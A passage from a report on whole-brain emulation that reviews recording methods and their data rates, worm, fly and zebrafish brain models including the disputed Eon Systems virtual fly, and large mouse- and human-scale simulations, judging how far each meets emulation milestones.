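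Small errors in a slow rule also accumulate. Suppose a model's synapses grow 0.1 percent too strong every hour. After a day, the error is only 2.4 percent, which might not affect behaviour. After 30 days, the synapses are about twice as strong as they should be. Real neurons have mechanisms that counteract this sort of drift, and Prinz and colleagues think these may be how different animals reach the same rhythm with different parameters. An emulation that included them might correct some of its own errors, but researchers would have to discover those rules too.

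A modeller could avoid all of this by fixing every synapse at its scanned strength. The emulation might behave convincingly for seconds or minutes, but it would not be human-level AI, which has to be able to learn.

A brain emulation with fixed synapses could still learn in some ways. A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and the emulation could likewise hold some information in its continuing activity. But a brain's activity changes completely between waking and sleep, so it is a poor way to store a skill for a month. People with severe amnesia can often still learn new movements through practice, and an emulation with fixed synapses could not do even that. Engineers could give it an external memory, as they do with language models, but it would then no longer learn the way a brain does.

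### Modulators, gap junctions and glia

Three other parts of the nervous system may matter, and researchers know less about each of them than about ordinary synapses.

The crustacean ganglion produces many different rhythms depending on which neuromodulators reach it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, so the possible signals are becoming clearer. But a receptor's presence on a cell doesn't show when the signal arrives or what it does. Fluorescent sensors can track neuromodulators in living animals, but only a small fraction of the hundreds that exist.

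Gap junctions are channels that let electrical current flow directly from one neuron to another. The original worm map recorded about 600, compared with about 5,000 chemical synapses. Glia are non-neuronal cells that support neurons and can influence their signalling. The Transmitter's survey *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) lists progress in studying glia among the reasons neuroscience is moving away from a "neurocentric view". Zanichelli and colleagues say that the functional importance of gap junctions and glia is still poorly understood, so nobody can say with confidence whether an emulation could leave either out.

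### Recording living neurons

Recordings of living brains supply the functional parameters that a scan misses, and researchers check the finished model against the same recordings. Three recording methods can resolve single neurons.

Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires. This method covers the most neurons, but calcium rises and falls slowly and cameras often take only 1 to 30 images a second, so individual spikes blur together in many types of neuron. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond to the electrical signal itself. It can be fast enough to show spikes, but the light is faint and the recordings are short. Electrodes are fine wires or probes that pick up spikes to within a millisecond, but they have to be pushed into the brain and detect only nearby neurons.

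| Method | Neurons at once, 2008 | Neurons at once, 2025 | Shows single spikes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging | A few thousand | About 1 million (mouse cortex) | Often not |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds | Tens of thousands (larval zebrafish) | Yes |
| Electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand | Yes |

The most complete recordings of a nervous system cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, mostly with calcium imaging. The worm has only 302 neurons, but they are hard to record because its body bends as it moves, so software has to track each cell while the whole nervous system changes shape. Randi and colleagues measured 186 of the 188 neurons in the worm's head, but only by combining recordings from many worms.

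Zanichelli and colleagues measure progress with a data rate, which is the number of neurons recorded at once multiplied by the effective number of samples per second from each. They cap the effective sampling rate at 200 per second so that electrodes, which sample extremely fast, don't dominate the comparison.

Suppose a microscope records one million mouse neurons at two images a second, producing two million samples a second. The maximum for a whole mouse brain is 14 billion, with 70 million neurons sampled 200 times a second. The recording therefore includes about 1.4 percent of the neurons but reaches only 0.014 percent of the maximum data rate. At 30 images a second, it would reach 0.2 percent.

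| Recording | Neurons | Samples a second, each | Data rate | Share of the animal's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely moving worm | 150 | 1.7 | 255 | 0.4% |
| Mouse, calcium imaging (assumed speed) | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 million | 0.014% |
| Mouse, electrodes (assumed number of neurons) | 5,000 | 200 (capped) | 1 million | 0.007% |

The electrodes record from a two-hundredth as many neurons as the microscope, at half its data rate. But they are better for detecting which of two neurons fires first. This matters because certain synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the order when the two fire within a few hundredths of a second of each other. The microscope takes images half a second apart, so it can't show that order, however many neurons the images include.

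The measure also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts, so ten seconds scores as well as ten hours. Nor does it account for noise, or for whether the neurons' activity was informative. And 200 samples a second is probably more than the worm needs, because most of its neurons seem not to spike. A better measure for emulation would include duration and the range of behaviour recorded.

By this measure, recording has improved about 100-fold since 2008, with the data rate doubling roughly every two and a half years. The number of neurons recorded has doubled about every two years with calcium imaging, if "a few thousand" means 3,000, and about every four years with electrodes, if they went from 300 neurons to 5,000. These rough figures are based on record-setting experiments, and ordinary laboratories record far fewer neurons.

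### The limits in mammals

If the number of neurons recorded by calcium imaging keeps growing at its past rate, it would reach the number in a mouse brain in about 12 years, but physical limits may prevent this. A larval zebrafish is tiny and transparent, but a mouse's brain scatters light, so microscopes can usually see single neurons only in about the top millimetre. Brighter light reaches a little deeper, but it also heats the tissue.

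Electrodes can reach any depth, but they take up space. If one set of probes records 5,000 neurons, a mouse brain would need 14,000 sets, or about 32 in every cubic millimetre. The probes would destroy much of the brain long before they reached that density. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete single-neuron recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

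This problem doesn't affect mapping, because fixed tissue lasts and a team can spend years cutting and imaging it. As a result, researchers may one day have complete wiring maps of mammal brains but activity data for only a small part of those brains.

Perturbation is also hard to scale. Randi and colleagues could activate up to 80 neurons in each 40-minute session. Each activation tests one neuron's effect on all the others in view, so the number of activations needed grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of pairs. Even so, activating every neuron once, at 30 seconds each, would take 35 days for a larval zebrafish and about 67 years for a mouse. Each neuron would also need more than one trial because responses vary. Activating several neurons at a time would be quicker but would mix their effects.

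The worm team saved time by dividing the work across 113 animals. They could do this because every worm has the same neurons, which researchers can identify by name. Neurons in one mouse have no exact counterparts in another, so results from different mice can only be combined by cell type or position.

### Learning from small brains

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around these limits. In worms, fish and flies, researchers would record and perturb as much of the nervous system as possible, then scan the same animals with labels for important proteins. They would use the paired data to train a model that predicts how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Once the model worked on animals that weren't in its training data, they would apply it to a scan of a mouse brain and eventually a human one, where full recordings are impossible. A few recordings from the larger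 brain could correct the model's errors, much as a few recordings did in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations.

The plan makes sense because it makes the hardest measurements in the animals where they are feasible. But it assumes that the relation between structure and function carries over from small animals to mammals, and there are reasons to doubt this. Many worm neurons use smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, so data from them can do little to help a model predict when a mammal's neuron will spike. The receiving side of a worm's synapses also has only about half as many kinds of protein as a mammal's. Randi and colleagues warn that neuropeptides may work unusually well in such a small animal because they have only a short distance to drift. A model trained on worms might exaggerate their speed and reach in a mouse. Fish and flies are better sources of data on spiking, but mammal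 brains contain cell types that they lack.

The scan might also leave out something essential. If two synapses look identical and carry the same labelled proteins but behave differently, no amount of training data will let a model tell them apart. Researchers would have to find the property that distinguishes them and a way to label it, then scan new animals. The missing information is most likely to concern learning rules, because the animals' recordings would be too short to show slow changes.

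The shortage of paired data could cause a less obvious failure. A model trained on too few animals might learn the average behaviour of each cell type and score well on most neurons, while missing the differences between individuals.

Researchers can look for some of these failures before anyone pays for a whole mouse brain. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* notes that both wiring and activity are available for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the MICrONS sample of mouse cortex. A team could train its model on fish and flies, give it only the structure of these mouse neurons, and compare its predictions with their recorded activity. If the predictions were no better than guesses based on each neuron's type and position, the method would not be ready for a mouse. Success would support using the method for the fast behaviour of visual cortex, but would not test the learning rules.

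## What do models of worm, fish and fly brains show?

Researchers have more complete data on worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies than on any larger animal, so if brain emulation works, it should work on them first. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Several groups have since built models that crawl up a chemical gradient, predict which neurons make a fly feed, or forecast activity across most of a fish's brain, but none comes close to reproducing the animal's full behaviour.

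### From OpenWorm to BAAIWorm

Computer models of the worm go back at least to 1991, when two researchers published a biophysical model of its crawling. The best-known project, OpenWorm, began in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an open collaboration to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The software is modular, so anyone with better data on one part of the worm can replace the model of that part.

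A later overview by Sarma and colleagues, also called *OpenWorm* (2018), describes two main modules: c302, which simulates the neurons, and Sibernetic, which simulates a soft body in liquid or gel. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, c302 can run anything from simple point neurons to detailed ones with several compartments and individual ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. Researchers had recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated the rest from related channels in other species. Signals travelled only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm could crawl but couldn't sense the results of its own movement.

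Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, built a separate model with 279 of the worm's 302 neurons. In the model, neural activity produces muscle forces that change the body's posture, and forces on the body alter neural activity. They tested the model by injecting current into its neurons and pushing on its body, and it produced locomotion.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, models fewer neurons in much more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues say the team took the shapes of the neurons and much of the body from OpenWorm, then added 14 types of ion channel, wiring from the connectome, and recordings of the worm's electrical and calcium activity. The network has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long. It controls a body with 96 muscles, and the body's movement feeds back into the network.

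The team could check only five of these neurons against patch-clamp recordings, which measure a single cell's electrical behaviour through a fine glass pipette. They chose values for the other 131 according to each neuron's function. They had even less direct evidence about the synapses. An optimisation program adjusted the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. The team did not strictly require each synapse to match its neurotransmitter, so a connection that excites its target in the worm could inhibit it in the model.

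The fitted network roughly reproduces how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together. Its mean squared error is 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This match is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because the team had tuned them to produce realistic activity, and Prinz and colleagues found that very different synapses can produce the same activity even in a circuit of three neurons.

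BAAIWorm moves towards a chemical attractant with a zigzag crawl that resembles a real worm's. When the team removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the network's activity changed and the model crawled forward less well, so the network contributes to the movement. But removing a whole class of parts is a crude test, and the team did it only in the model. Perturbing single neurons in both the worm and the model would be more informative.

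This zigzag crawl is BAAIWorm's only behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe no rule for changing its synapses after fitting, so it apparently cannot learn. Real worms learn to approach smells they associate with food and to avoid harmful chemicals. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides, although Randi and colleagues showed that these carry some of the signals missing from the wiring map.

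Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained general-purpose neural networks, rather than biological models, on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. For the type of network that improved most with extra data, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that trend held, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations, since they are not designed to reproduce the causes of the activity. They are a useful benchmark for emulations, because an emulation that predicted the same recordings less accurately would have a serious fault.

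### Does the worm show that the path is long?

A common argument against emulation, as Schons summarises it, is that scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, so they can hardly expect to emulate anything bigger. He accepts that the behaviour of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm is limited and often inaccurate, but considers both remarkable given how little money the work has received.

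Researchers have also seriously tried to emulate the worm for less than the forty years since the map appeared. OpenWorm started 25 years after the map, and Nemaload ran only from 2011 to 2013. For much of the time before that, researchers lacked the tools to measure what the wiring does. They first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues date the first whole-brain calcium imaging to 2014. Only in 2021 did researchers have a reliable way to identify nearly every neuron in a living worm. Even a well-funded team in 1990 would have had to guess most of the functional parameters.

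Researchers still have little data on the worm. One recent study recorded about 60 freely moving worms for a total of about 17 hours. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to work out how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues found no public funding proposal for this project. They also note that no focused research organisation, a type of body designed for projects that need many kinds of expertise, is dedicated to the worm. In 2021, Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called for an institute to bring the necessary specialists together.

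This explains much of the delay well, but it also implies that a complete wiring map left most of the work undone. The claim about funding is harder to assess because nobody has run a well-funded project. If poor tools were the main problem, progress should speed up now that better ones exist. BAAIWorm is a small step toward that.

The worm may also be unusually hard to emulate, given its neuropeptides, its mostly non-spiking neurons and its constantly bending body. Although worms have a fixed set of neurons, 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and it isn't clear how much these differences matter. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, say that worm simulation has only recently begun to work, and only for a few behaviours, but they warn against relying too heavily on this example. Some of the encouraging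 results they cite instead are very large simulations, which are better evidence of computing power than of accurate parameters.

The fruit fly is a fairer comparison. It has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, but researchers can switch chosen types of neuron on or off much more easily in flies than in most animals.

### How much can a fly's wiring predict?

Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of almost the whole adult fly brain from the FlyWire connectome. The model has over 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a common kind of point neuron. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage, and between spikes the voltage drifts back towards a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

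The model calculates the strength of the connection from neuron A to neuron B with a simple rule:

strength = sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × W

The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The team inferred the sign from earlier predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter. W is the strength of a single synapse and is the same throughout the brain. So if A makes ten synapses onto B and five onto C, each of its spikes affects B twice as strongly as C.

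W was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other constants, such as how quickly the voltage leaks away, came from earlier studies.

The model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it has no gap junctions. It treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory signals rather than as modulators. Its synapses never change, so it can't form a lasting memory.

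The model nevertheless predicted experiments well. The team concentrated on the systems for feeding and for grooming the antennae. They compared the model with calcium recordings, silenced neurons in both the model and real flies, and used light to activate neurons that the model predicted would trigger a behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. The model also suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding, which was a new finding. In a companion study, Sapkal and colleagues used the model to help identify two ways a fly's brain can stop the fly from walking.

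These are perturbation tests on a real animal, so they are much stronger evidence than a match with recordings. The type of test may also explain why the fly model did better than the worm and lobster results would suggest. Whether silencing a neuron stops a fly from feeding depends largely on the routes signals can take, which a connectome shows well. The exact timing of a rhythm depends more on each cell's excitability and the balance between synapses.

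The 91 percent figure is still hard to interpret without a comparison. For example, if most of the tested neurons had no effect on feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would also score well. Running the same tests on a version of the model with shuffled wiring would show how much the connectome contributed. The tests also covered only a small part of what the brain does, and the team had used one of the two systems to set W.

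Lappalainen and colleagues made the opposite trade-off in their model of the fly visual system. It covers only about 45,000 neurons, roughly a third of the fly's brain, but has many more adjustable parameters. Each of its 64 cell types has its own resting voltage and response speed, which makes 128 parameters. Each connected pair of types also has its own synaptic strength. There could be up to 4,096 such pairs, but far fewer types connect.

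To set these numbers, the team showed the model frames from an animated film and trained it to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point. A separate neural network computed these estimates from the model's activity. The team then checked whether individual cell types behaved as they do in flies. The model reproduced the split between cells that respond to brightening and cells that respond to darkening, and the preferred directions of movement of two well-studied cell types, T4 and T5. The model performed much worse when the team altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses, a kind of control that the 91 percent figure lacks.

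Cowley and colleagues (2024) started from behaviour instead of wiring. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male in each experimental condition. They trained an artificial neural network with one unit for each type, switching off the matching unit for data from flies with silenced neurons. The network's activity had a correlation of about 35 percent with neural recordings not used in training. The network is a simulation by design, but its training shows how perturbations can push a model towards the right internal causes even without a connectome.

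### Giving the fly a body

These brain models need a body to produce movement. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) review "neuromechanical digital twins", which join a model of neural control to a simulated body. Their laboratory develops NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly based on an X-ray scan. The first version could walk and groom. The second, in 2024, added vision and smell, and used the visual model from Lappalainen and colleagues in a task where one virtual fly follows another. Vaxenburg and colleagues built another virtual fly that can also fly, controlled by an artificial neural network trained to imitate real flight paths.

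In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly beside an animation of its brain activity. The fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim that a complete brain emulation was producing several behaviours for the first time. A few days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

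The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a combination of three published parts: the brain model from Shiu and colleagues, the visual model from Lappalainen and colleagues, and the NeuroMechFly body. They run in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
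2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as walking forward, turning or grooming.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Most of the neurons in the third step are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon chose a handful of the more than 1,000 in a fly and set the link between their activity and the body's movements partly by hand. Slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, already trained to imitate a walking fly, move the legs. Eon calls the visual model's activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does, and acknowledges that plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

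The LessWrong essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that Eon's brain model does much less than viewers of the video would assume. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command into coordinated steps, and the model has none of them. The essay argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the entire connectome and made the body groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk forward.

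The feeding is especially weak evidence. In Eon's virtual fly, the proboscis responds to MN9, and Shiu and colleagues had set their brain model's one free parameter so that sugar would activate MN9. The fly therefore eats when it touches sugar because of how the model was adjusted.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington soon showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that the brain model connected to it is accurate. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a second network to translate the worm network's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, but a worm has no legs, so its connectome can't contain instructions for using them. The trained network must have supplied most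 of the skill.

The experiment doesn't reproduce Eon's system. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well but didn't test this. The journal's reviewers asked for that test, and for one with a shuffled connectome. They also pointed out that worms move rhythmically, so the worm network might have supplied a useful rhythm. Another reviewer wondered how the team could have recognised that the model was meaningless if they hadn't deliberately made it that way.

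Outside experts broadly agreed with the criticism of Eon. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says any random network connected to the body in the same way might produce a walking fly. He notes that Eon has not published the details needed to tell whether its model is more accurate than a random network. According to the article, Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas the company describes controllers trained by imitation.

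Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload unless it had very good evidence.

Eon could settle part of this dispute by shuffling the connectome while keeping the number of synapses and everything else the same. It could then measure how often the real and shuffled versions find the food, how long they take and whether they groom at the right times. If the real wiring did no better, the brain model would be contributing nothing specific to a fly. If it did better, the company would have shown something new about the connectome. Carboncopies suggests also checking whether the model's internal dynamics follow known biological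 patterns. Success on both tests would be good evidence for the model, though only for a few behaviours.

The missing nerve cord is an important gap. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord published in June 2026. The map suggests that local circuits throughout the nervous system work together to coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain simply issues commands to the body. Future models can use this wiring, but they will still need functional parameters for the muscles and the nerve cord's neurons.

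### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

Models of the larval zebrafish usually start from recordings because researchers can image most of its transparent brain but don't yet have a finished wiring map. ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, turns one such recording into a standard test. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team held one larva's head still and imaged more than 70,000 neurons, probably 70 to 80 percent of the total, about once a second for two hours.

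The fish saw nine kinds of display, including moving stripes, random dots and flashes of light and dark. Its tail was free, and electrodes picked up signals from the nerves that control it. The display changed in response to these signals, so the fish could "swim" through a virtual scene.

The task is to predict later brain activity from earlier activity. Models train on about 70 percent of the recording, drawn from eight of the nine kinds of display. The team tests them on unused parts of those eight and on the ninth. The score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and recorded brightness.

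The first entries fall into two groups. Time-series models extract a separate activity trace for each neuron and predict how it will continue. A video model by Immer and colleagues works directly on the three-dimensional images and predicts the next ones. The video model was more accurate when the models were given only a short stretch of past activity, but the two approaches did about equally well with a longer stretch. On the unfamiliar display, the video model predicted the next image better than later ones. Training it on two other fish first didn't help.

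The task is difficult partly because there is little data. A model has to learn how 70,000 neurons interact from 70% of a two-hour recording, which at one image a second is about 5,000 images. Calcium imaging is also roughly 100 times slower than the fastest neurons in a larval zebrafish, so a model could do well on ZAPBench and still contain no information about the timing of spikes.

The most interesting question for emulation is whether wiring would improve the predictions, and it can't be answered yet. Researchers imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope after the recording, so modellers will eventually be able to give a program the connectome as well as the past activity. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome to be released in about a year, but a fully proofread map was still unavailable in September 2026. If the wiring turned out not to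 help, it could be because wiring matters little, because one image a second is too slow to reveal its effects, or because the models can't use it effectively.

Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) got encouraging results from a much smaller circuit, a part of the zebrafish brainstem that controls eye position. They mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish and built a very simple model in which the number of synapses set the strength of each connection. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish, so at least some of what was learned from one animal's wiring applies to the species.

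Liu and colleagues (2024) built simZFish, a simulated zebrafish with a seven-segment body and two cameras for eyes. It uses vision to hold its position when its surroundings seem to drift. They also put the controller into a swimming robot, which held its place in moving water. But simZFish simulates only this one reflex. Each unit in the controller represents the average activity of many neurons, and the team based the connections on recordings and behaviour instead of a connectome.

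### Which models meet the threshold?

The table compares the main models with some of the requirements for a minimal brain emulation. The last column is a judgement, not a published score.

| Model | Wiring | Neurons | Cell types | Neuron model | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Composite of several worms | 302 | Many values estimated from other species | Point or compartment | Arguable |
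| BAAIWorm | Worm connectome | 136 of 302 (45%) | Five neurons measured, the rest grouped | Compartment | No |
| Shiu and colleagues, fly | One fly's connectome | Over 127,400 (about 91%) | Mainly excitatory and inhibitory | Point | Narrowly misses |
| Lappalainen and colleagues, fly vision | Partial maps of the visual system | About 45,000 (a third) | 64 | No spikes | No |
| simZFish | No connectome | Groups of neurons | A few functional types | Firing rates | No |
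| ZAPBench video model | None | Predicts activity of over 70,000 | None | None | No |

Eon's fly uses the brain model from Shiu and colleagues, so it gets the same result. That model has enough neurons under the 90 percent rule but not under the 95 percent rule on the report's website. It falls short mainly on cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Connections alone don't capture cell type, because two neurons with the same inputs can respond differently, which this model can't represent.

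OpenWorm is hard to score because it is a set of tools whose users can choose how detailed the neurons are. A version with the whole connectome and compartment neurons might meet a generous reading of the minimum, but the minimum doesn't measure accuracy. The requirement to run on the timescale of spikes also suits flies better than worms.

The 2008 milestones are more demanding, and nobody has met the ones for emulating a eutelic organism (one with a fixed number of cells, such as the worm) or an insect. The worm models reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours. The insect milestone requires learning, but the best fly model has fixed synapses.

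Researchers have made more progress on the preparatory milestones. NeuroMechFly and the body from Vaxenburg and colleagues are good candidates for body simulation, although nobody has used one to fool a real fly. BAAIWorm and Eon's fly are early examples of organism simulation because they combine neural control, a body and surroundings, but neither covers enough behaviour to complete that milestone.

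Among the emulation milestones, these models have the strongest claim to partial emulation, which covers a single neural system. The fly's feeding circuit in the model from Shiu and colleagues is a fairly good candidate. Its wiring came from one fly, and the team tested its predictions by silencing and activating neurons in living flies. The main objection is that the scan didn't supply the functional parameters, so the team gave every synapse the same strength and took the neurons' properties from earlier work. The circuit can reasonably be counted as a partial emulation at a coarse level of detail, but it doesn't prove that a scan can reveal function.

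Sandberg and Bostrom were right that people could attempt an invertebrate emulation in 2008, and OpenWorm did so three years later. But their statement made success seem much closer than it was. In 2008, nobody had recorded a whole worm brain at work, and there was no map of an adult insect's brain until 2024.

Progress has also not followed the order of brain size. The best-tested model is of the fly, because the genetic tools available for flies let researchers check what individual types of neuron do. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for this when they said researchers might skip the worm. To reach the invertebrate milestone, the next fly model would need plasticity rules and some treatment of neuromodulators, and it would then have to learn from an electric shock about as quickly as a real fly does.

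## What do mouse-scale and human-scale simulations show?

The number of neurons in a simulation mostly reflects the power of the computer that runs it. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a run on Japan's K computer with 1.86 billion neurons, about 26 times as many as a mouse has. The run used 82,944 of the machine's nodes and took 41 minutes to compute one second of brain time. Nobody has emulated a mouse in the more than ten years since then.

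Once programmers have a model of one neuron, adding a billion more takes more memory and processors but no new knowledge of brains, because the program can connect the neurons at random. The fly model from Shiu and colleagues is much smaller, but it needed a scanned brain and tests on living flies.

Simulations with the same number of neurons can also differ in how detailed each neuron is. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple point neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond to simulate, while a neuron with explicit ion channels can take over a thousand. The number of connections per neuron varies too. Hala Point, a computer with chips designed to imitate neurons, has room for 1.15 billion neurons but only about 110 synapses for each, compared with roughly 2,000 per neuron in a human brain.

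### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Schons notes that critics of emulation often point to the Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in a 2009 talk that a simulated human brain could follow within ten years.

The project's best-known result is Markram and colleagues' 2015 model of a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. It had about 31,000 neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 37 million synapses. The team had no connectome of the tissue, so it packed digitised neuron shapes into a virtual volume and used rules to decide where they would connect. The paper reported that the model reproduced a range of laboratory experiments without further tuning. This is better evidence than most larger simulations provide, but the model covered a tiny part of a rat's brain and had no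 behaviour to test.

The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and the project moved away from simulating a whole brain and towards shared tools and data. When it ended in 2023, it had supported useful infrastructure, including the NEST simulation software and the SpiNNaker computer, but had not produced a working simulation of a human or rodent brain. Its failure to meet the original goal is good evidence against Markram's timetable, but weaker evidence against emulation itself, since neither project had a mammalian connectome to work from.

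### Mouse cortex and the JUPITER projection

In 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 nodes. It had about 200 times fewer neurons than the K computer run, despite the much faster machine, but these were biophysical neurons, which model the cell's electrical behaviour in more detail than point neurons do.

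The cortex contains only about 13 percent of a mouse's neurons, so the run falls far short of a whole brain. No one has mapped the synapses of an entire mouse cortex, so the wiring came from partial data and statistics. The run shows that a supercomputer can simulate detailed neurons at this scale, and a future team with a real connectome could use similar software.

The largest network that Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) had about 230 million neurons. It used 1,024 GPUs, the chips that also train most AI systems, on the Leonardo supercomputer. They concluded that their method could reach 20 billion neurons, slightly more than the human cortex has, and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. The 20-billion-neuron simulation often linked to JUPITER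 is this projection.

To estimate the requirements of larger networks, the team had four GPUs each build their share of the network as though thousands of others were building the rest. This measures memory use and construction time, but no spikes travel between the parts. The network was a standard benchmark with one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons, connected at random, so even a full-size run on JUPITER would not model any person's cortex.

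The same paper includes a smaller model with a stronger biological basis. It represents one square millimetre of each of 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. On 32 GPUs, it ran about 15 times slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues compared its spike statistics with those from an earlier version of their software. This tests whether the new version computes the same model, but not whether the model accurately describes macaque cortex.

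### Eighty-six billion neurons

Two teams have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They scanned the brain of one author, Jianfeng Feng, with MRI and divided it into 23,863 small blocks, or voxels. They set the number of neurons in each voxel from its amount of grey matter, and the probability of a connection between any two voxels from a type of MRI that tracks water moving along nerve fibres.

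An average voxel contains 3.6 million neurons, and the scan doesn't show which of them connect to which, or in which direction. So the program had to choose individual connections at random within the statistical rules. The model has the size and rough layout of Feng's brain, but none of its synapses is a copy of one of his.

The paper's figures for inputs per neuron add up to about 23.9 trillion synapses, almost exactly half the reported total. This is probably because each connection acts through two types of receptor and counts twice in the total.

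The often-quoted speed of this simulation, 1/120 of real time, applies only when the neurons fire 30 times a second. The simulation was 79 times slower than real time at 15 spikes a second and 65 times slower at 7. Baseline rates in human cortex are usually lower still, so the last figure is the most relevant. At that speed, simulating one day would take just over two months.

Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. At rest, the model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with Feng's. The team had continually adjusted the strength of the model's synapses to follow the same recording, so this figure measures how well the model could fit the data.

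The fitting also shows why the neuron count matters so little. Lu and colleagues fitted a network of 200 million neurons, then used the resulting statistics to set up larger ones. They report that networks of any larger size could produce highly consistent MRI signals. Making the model 430 times bigger therefore added almost nothing that this test could detect. The recording contained about 9.5 million measurements, or one for every 5 million synapses in the full model, which is too few to determine each synapse individually.

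In a second, more demanding experiment, Feng rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures while in the scanner. The team adjusted the input to the model's primary visual cortex so that activity there matched his, then let the signals spread through the rest of the model. The model's activity correlated with Feng's at 0.98 in the fitted area, but at about 0.53 on average across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings inferred from the model's activity correlated with his own at 0.575. This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries useful information, though the model had received his visual cortex activity as input and a separate statistical program produced the ratings.

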